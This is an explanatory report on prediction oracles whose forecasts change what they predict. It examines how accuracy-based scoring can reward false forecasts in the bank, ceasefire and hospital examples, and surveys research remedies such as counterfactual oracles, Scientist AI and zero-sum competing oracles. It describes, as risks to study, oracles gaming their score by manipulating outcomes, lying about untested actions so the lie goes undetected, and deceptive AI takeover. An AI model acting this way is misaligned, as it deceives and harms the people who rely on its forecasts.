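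Nobody knows how to train an oracle to ignore all this. Erasure rewards it for describing a hypothetical world but doesn't remove its knowledge that people will usually read the description. Rubi and Johannes think the oracle would be safer if, as Byrnes proposed, it had no knowledge that its answers reached anyone. Engineers would then have to find and remove that knowledge, or censor the training data so heavily that the oracle couldn't infer it even from the fact that machines can make predictions. Either approach might make its forecasts worse.

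How much this matters depends on how bad the self-fulfilling forecasts are likely to be. Rubi and Johannes are somewhat reassured that people have to go along with a forecast for it to come true. People who hear that their plan will end badly can drop it. Hubinger and colleagues reply that this only favours futures that look good to the people reading about them. This check also fails when people make things worse by protecting themselves. A buyer who expects a chip shortage does well to stockpile, even if stockpiling causes the shortage.

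### A stand-in oracle, or a world without oracles

Rubi and Johannes suggest giving the hypothetical world a simple stand-in oracle that always publishes the same probabilities. People there would have a forecast to read, so they wouldn't build another oracle, and the chain of predictions would stop after one step. Armstrong's simulation similarly publishes 0 in place of an erased answer.

If the stand-in forecasts a 4% rise in semiconductor prices and buyers average the forecasts they see, the real oracle answers 5.2%. Publishing that answer makes prices rise by about 6.2%, so readers still get a figure that is too low. The choice of stand-in can matter even more for the startup founder's company. If the stand-in always forecasts 0.5, the real oracle answers 0.42, but if it always forecasts 0.1 or 0.9, the real oracle gives the same number. Whoever sets the stand-in's forecast can therefore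 decide whether the company survives. Rubi and Johannes warn that the oracle itself must not influence that choice.

The more drastic remedy is to ask about a world where nobody can build an oracle. This would stop oracles from reacting to one another, but that world may be too different from the real one for the answers to be useful. Rubi and Johannes think this approach could still produce good research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the release of very capable AI. A forecast of semiconductor prices would also be less accurate, because it would leave out much of the demand from AI companies.

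It is also hard to say what the ban should cover, since trading programs and opinion polls make forecasts too. Engineers also cannot use erasure to train for a world without oracles, because they cannot make oracles impossible on a day chosen at random and record what happens.

### Asking a language model about a world that ignores it

Users of a language model could ask it to predict a world in which people ignore its forecasts. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that the most likely explanation, according to the model, might be that a deceptive AI has already taken over. The model would then predict what that AI would write.

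They prefer a description in which people promise beforehand to ignore the model if a random number generator gives a certain result. This provides an innocent reason for ignoring it, though a suspicious one remains possible. Suppose the generator gives that result one time in 1,000, and the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance that a deceptive AI has rigged it to do so every time. Once the result appears, the chance of rigging rises to about 1%. If the generator gave that result one time in ten, the chance would be only about 0.01%, but people would have to ignore a tenth of the forecasts.

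Another problem is that other predictors may expect people to read the model's answer and may base their own forecasts on it, so the answer can influence the predicted world indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about asking the model to assume that people ignore its answer. They are somewhat more hopeful about describing a world with no powerful AI.

They also suggest asking only about the past, such as the months between the end of the model's training data and its completion. A model that correctly treats those months as over has no way to change them. This rules out forecasts of next year's prices, but might still let users ask what a group of researchers could have discovered. One weakness is that the model has evidence that somebody built it, and may fit its account of the past around its own creation.

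### How Scientist AI handles its own influence

The proposals for Scientist AI began with a similar assumption. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes letting users ask what will happen if the system's answer has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it at once. If that assumption flatly contradicts what the system has learned, the question has no definite answer, because the probability of an event given an impossible condition is zero divided by zero, which could take any value.

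By 2026 the emphasis had moved to asking what each possible answer would cause. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to avoid both the errors of a predictor that ignores its own influence and the incentives of one that accounts for it. They propose training the predictor only on questions such as "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for many values of *q*. The predictor then estimates how the probability of Y depends on *q* without having to choose a *q* to output.

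Bengio and colleagues write this as a requirement on the forecast *q* that the system finally publishes:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*))

Here *Q* is the predictor, *y* is the event, *x* is the background information, and *Q̃* is the published forecast. The "do" means that somebody sets the published forecast to *q*, regardless of the predictor's own estimate. This matters because an honest forecast is also evidence. If investors learn that an excellent forecaster gives a startup a 10% chance, they may infer that its product is poor. Setting the forecast to 10% can frighten them off, but it can't make the product worse. A predictor that handles "do" correctly therefore accounts for the forecast's effect on the company's future without revising its estimate of the company's past.

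Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open problem whether a predictor can learn to answer such questions accurately. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Real cases are harder to check. If the system publishes 90% and investors fund the startup, nobody finds out what would have happened after a forecast of 10%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts that are correct about conditions people can observe from forecasts that are also correct about conditions that never arise.

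When several forecasts would come true, something still has to choose one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't depend on consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future. For the startup, that would presumably be 80%, the closest of the three to an even chance. That is better for the founder than 10%, but only by luck, and 80% is the unstable forecast. The selection code in Bengio and colleagues' design would instead apply criteria such as safety.

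An oracle might also try to make a forecast come true after giving it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the system, gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts defeat and then loses on purpose. An oracle's later answers could similarly help make an earlier forecast come true. LawZero relies on training with fixed data to remove the motive.

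Bengio and colleagues state their safety result for a single predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work. If OpenAI and DeepMind each used a Scientist AI, neither could determine which of its own forecasts would come true without the other's forecast. Suppose prices could settle into either a boom or a slump, and OpenAI's criteria favoured the boom while DeepMind's favoured the slump. If buyers averaged the two forecasts, both would probably be wrong.

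## The bank forecast that scores best when it is false

An oracle rewarded for accuracy can score better with a false forecast than a true one, though most of the stories assume it will publish something true. In Armstrong's simulation, a forecast of −2.5 was wrong every time but had a lower penalty than either true forecast. This can also happen with a much simpler response curve.

In this made-up example, an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail. Gloomy forecasts lead some depositors to withdraw their money, so the bank's actual probability of failure is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the published probability. The only true forecast is one third, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The oracle's operators use the Brier score, which is the quadratic rule written as a penalty. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it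 survives.

If the oracle publishes one third, the bank fails one time in three. The penalty is (2/3)² = 4/9 if the bank fails and (1/3)² = 1/9 if it survives, so the expected penalty is 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 0.222. If the oracle publishes zero, the bank fails one time in five. The penalty is then 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, so the expected penalty is 0.200. The oracle therefore expects a lower penalty if it falsely says that the bank cannot fail.

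### Why the false forecast wins

A proper scoring rule is supposed to prevent this. If *S*(*p*, *q*) is the expected score for publishing *p* when the true probability is *q*, the rule is proper if *S*(*q*, *q*) is at least as high as *S*(*p*, *q*) for every *p*. It is strictly proper if *q* is the only forecast with the highest expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the definition holds *q* fixed as *p* varies, and here *q* changes with *p*.

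*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* splits the expected Brier penalty into two parts:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the oracle's error. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, and ranges from zero for a certain outcome to 0.25 for an even chance. An oracle that can't influence events can only reduce the first part, so it does best by being honest, but the bank's oracle can reduce both.

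| Forecast published | Chance of failure | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.6 | 0.440 | 0.026 | 0.246 | 0.272 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

Lowering the forecast from one third to zero adds 0.040 for error but removes 0.062 for uncertainty. The total is 0.2 + 0.2*p², where p is the forecast, so a forecast of zero scores best.

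The false forecast happens to lower this bank's chance of failure from 33% to 20%, but depositors who believe they face no risk still face that 20% chance. The best-scoring forecast would harm a weaker bank. If that bank's probability of failure is 0.4 plus 0.4 times the forecast, the only true forecast is two thirds, but the best-scoring one is 1. The oracle announces that the bank is certain to fail, which raises the chance of failure from 67% to 80%.

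Each of these banks has only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the problem doesn't come from being free to choose among several, which is Heitzig's worry.

The concert from the start of the report sells out with a probability of 0.25 plus half the forecast. Every forecast from 0 to 1 then has an expected penalty of exactly 0.25, so an oracle graded this way scores no better by giving the true forecast, 0.5, than by giving any other.

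Oesterheld and colleagues give their own bank example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match it. Of these three true forecasts, 10% and 90% have the lowest expected penalty, 0.09. But under their formula, a forecast of 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6%, and its expected penalty is 0.054. An oracle that minimised its expected penalty would therefore publish this false forecast even though three true ones were available.

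### How false the best-scoring forecast can be

With two outcomes and the Brier score, a little calculus shows how large the error is. If the best-scoring forecast *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

where *f* is the response curve and *f*′ its slope, meaning how much the true probability rises for each unit added to the forecast. If readers push events towards the forecast, the oracle exaggerates, publishing a figure further from 50% than the truth. The error vanishes only if the slope at that point is exactly zero or the forecast is exactly 50%.

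Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version of this result for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. If the response curve is drawn at random from a reasonable range of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome altogether. They also proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only self-fulfilling forecast does not score best, even if readers' reactions shrink every difference between forecasts.

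They then show that, under the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most half the steepest slope *L* of the response curve. If *L* is below 1, the best-scoring forecast is at most *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) from the self-fulfilling one. The first bank, with a slope of 0.4, reaches both limits. Its forecast of zero is wrong by 0.2 and is 1/3 away from the self-fulfilling forecast. If readers barely react, with a slope of 0.05 for example, the error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

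The second limit is useless when the slope is close to 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues show in an appendix that no scoring rule can fix this. In their example, the response curve starts at 0.024, rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, and stays there. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.8. Suppose that this curve gives the chance that a ceasefire will hold. If the oracle publishes 80%, the forecast is true and its expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it publishes zero, the two sides give up on the ceasefire, its chance of holding falls to 2.4%, and the expected penalty is 0.024.

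The forecast of zero is nearly accurate, so the oracle's record would look excellent. But that forecast is 80 points away from the only one that is exactly true, and it has probably restarted a war. Someone who had checked the response curve beforehand and found only one self-fulfilling forecast, a harmless one, would have expected the oracle to be safe.

### What the simulations found

Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors typically are under the Brier score. For two outcomes, they used straight response curves with slopes between 0 and 1. The largest errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of 0.5. They shrank at steeper slopes, because a slope close to 1 makes almost any forecast nearly true.

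For questions with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 response curves at random and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. The other runs took too long. The forecasts' error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. A quarter of the forecasts had errors above 0.138. They conclude that errors greater than 5–10% are common in this setting. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.152 away from the self-fulfilling one.

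These results come from simulations with random curves, and no real readers took part. The simulated influence was also strong. The figures imply that, in the average case, the outcome could move by up to 0.56 for each unit of change in the forecast, compared with 0.4 for the bank. The theoretical limits were very loose with five outcomes, so knowing how strongly readers react would be little help in estimating the error in a particular case.

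### A repair that works for two outcomes

A different proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designers want, provided that the question has two outcomes and they know a limit on the slope. Such a rule penalizes small errors heavily compared with what the oracle gains by shifting the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast probability, at a rate *K*. The best-scoring forecast is wrong by the slope divided by *K*. With *K* = 40, the bank's oracle publishes 35% and the true chance of failure is 34%.

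The drawback is that, at *K* = 40, the rule penalizes a small error near two thirds almost 800 times as heavily as the same error near one half. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. A human forecaster would face the same imbalance. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine paying such a forecaster millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They proved that every scoring rule that guarantees small errors has this defect. The imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for forecasts between one quarter and three quarters.

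The repair also leaves the oracle favoring (approximately) either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, depending on the rule. The wording of the question can therefore determine whether a run is likely. For the newspaper's bank with *K* = 40, under the exponential rule, an oracle asked "Will there be a run?" has a reason to publish about 93%, and the chance of a run is then 92%. If the newspaper instead asks "Will the bank avoid a run?", the oracle makes avoiding one as likely as it can, and the chance of a run is roughly 9%.

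No such repair exists when there are three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any limit on readers' influence, there is a level of error that no proper scoring rule can prevent. As that limit is tightened, the best possible bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to it.

The exponential rule can reward an oracle for a false forecast. Suppose the bank may fail, survive alone or merge with a rival, and the rule attaches steep stakes to the probability of failure. Errors in dividing the remaining probability between survival and merger then lower the oracle's score only slightly. If falsely reporting that a merger was unlikely would frighten depositors and make failure more predictable, the oracle could score better by doing so. Attaching steep stakes to all three outcomes doesn't solve this, because the largest probability still carries far higher stakes than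 the other two. Most of the questions in the stories, such as what a company's profit will be or what a speech will say, also have many possible answers.

### Grading only the error

Another approach, proposed in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules*, is to leave uncertainty out of the grade by estimating only the error part of the penalty, (*p* − *q*)². An oracle graded this way gains nothing from a more predictable world, and all self-fulfilling forecasts score equally well.

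But nobody observes *q*. Suppose the oracle publishes the same forecast of zero for ten similar banks, and two fail. The observed failure rate is 0.2, so the squared gap is 0.04, but part of such a gap usually comes from luck. The method subtracts a correction for this, here 0.2 × 0.8 / 9 = 0.018, leaving a penalty of 0.022. Over many batches of ten, the average penalty would be exactly 0.04 for a forecast of zero and nothing for a forecast of one third.

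The method needs at least two independent outcomes for each forecast. Bank failures often aren't independent, because one failure can frighten the depositors of other banks. An election has only one result, so the method doesn't work for election forecasts.

Stop-gradients and counterfactual oracles can also avoid the incentive, without a new scoring rule.

### What changes in the stories

In some of the stories, the best-scoring forecast is still a true one. Voters in the bandwagon election react only to which candidate is ahead, so moving the forecast from 2% to 1% has no further effect on the result. The response curve is flat around each self-fulfilling forecast. In the first stock market example, the oracle forecasts the size of the move, and the noise in share prices is the same whatever it publishes, so it can't reduce its penalty by making the market calmer. The perverse donor's gift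 involves no chance, so £0 remains the best forecast.

The conclusion changes when readers react gradually and the question asks for a probability. The startup founder's oracle, for example, can give forecasts other than 10%, 80% and 90%, so people who checked only those three could miss the one it would publish.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example in which no forecast can be accurate. A hospital gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, that chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. The oracle publishes exactly 70% because that forecast scores best, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that leads to extra care. Since 70% is not above the threshold, the hospital withholds the extra care and 90% of these patients die.

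### Two oracles that compete

The obvious remedy is for the hospital to ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest oracle answers that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it, so the hospital provides the care. Neither forecast can change the probability it describes, as long as the forecasts affect the patients only through the hospital's choice.

But the oracle can influence the choice. If it is honest, the hospital provides the extra care, and the remaining 20% risk of death gives an expected penalty of 0.16. If it falsely says that 95% would die *with* the extra care, the hospital withholds it. The oracle is then graded on its honest forecast that 90% would die without the care, and the expected penalty is only 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives the care. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* describes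 a similar trick, in which a forecaster invents a terrible jam on an unpredictable road so that drivers take a more predictable one.

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always picks the action with the best forecast. One solution is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes. The hospital could do that by counting survivors, but in general people would have to specify what they want, which oracles were meant to avoid.

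Hudson instead uses two or more oracles and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. Every patient's outcome is equally uncertain for all of them, so the uncertainty cancels out. An oracle can raise its net score only by being more accurate than the others about the action the hospital takes.

In one version, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. With two oracles, lying fails in each of the following cases:

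- One oracle says that 95% would die with extra care, and the other honestly says 20%. The hospital believes the second and provides the care, and the liar ends up 0.56 points behind.
- One oracle says that only 5% would die without extra care. The hospital withholds the care, the deaths expose the lie, and the liar ends up 0.72 points behind.
- Both oracles say that 95% would die with extra care. They tie, but either could have gained 0.56 points by telling the truth.

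Hudson proved that when no oracle can gain by changing its answers, the decision-maker always takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and the oracles are honest about that action. They may still be somewhat wrong about the other actions, unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among those it finds acceptable. Hudson also proved that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and achieves this must have the same zero-sum form, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

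Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually picked the action with the forecast it most preferred, and Hudson designed the training so that the networks could score better by influencing that choice. Networks trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

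A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than training that only took away the reward for it. This is encouraging, but the world in the experiment was tiny, and the main theorems assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities. For future work, Hudson proposes tests with real data and a theory for oracles that have different information.

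### Where competition would help

Of the earlier stories, this method best suits the one about the company that receives a forecast of its profit, because a single owner makes the decision. The owner could ask for separate profit forecasts for closing, carrying on and betting everything on the risky project. These would be zero, $100,000 and an average of $10 million. Seeing that the zero is the forecast for closing, the owner would no longer take it as a sign of a hidden disaster. The owner should also ask how likely the project is to earn nothing.

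The actions must be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to visit without saying what they would order. The oracle can still influence the order, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which leads them to choose something cheap. An owner who asked about "investing in new technology" would leave similar room for the coded message about superintelligence. Adding detail needn't take long, because the decision-maker can repeatedly split the options in half and discard the worse half. Ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 options.

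The method doesn't work for the stock market, election, semiconductor market or startup forecasts, because many people react to each one and nobody decides what they all do. It also doesn't help with predictors that make self-fulfilling forecasts without trying to raise their score, such as the metal box or Armstrong's deluded oracle.

The bank also has many depositors and no single decision-maker, so Hudson's theorems don't cover it, but competition could still work. Suppose a newspaper published the average of two oracles' forecasts for the first bank and scored each oracle against the other. If one forecast one third, the other would lose by forecasting anything else. For example, a forecast of zero would lower the chance of failure to 27%, but the rival's forecast of one third would be closer to the truth, and the rival would benefit just as much from the reduced uncertainty.
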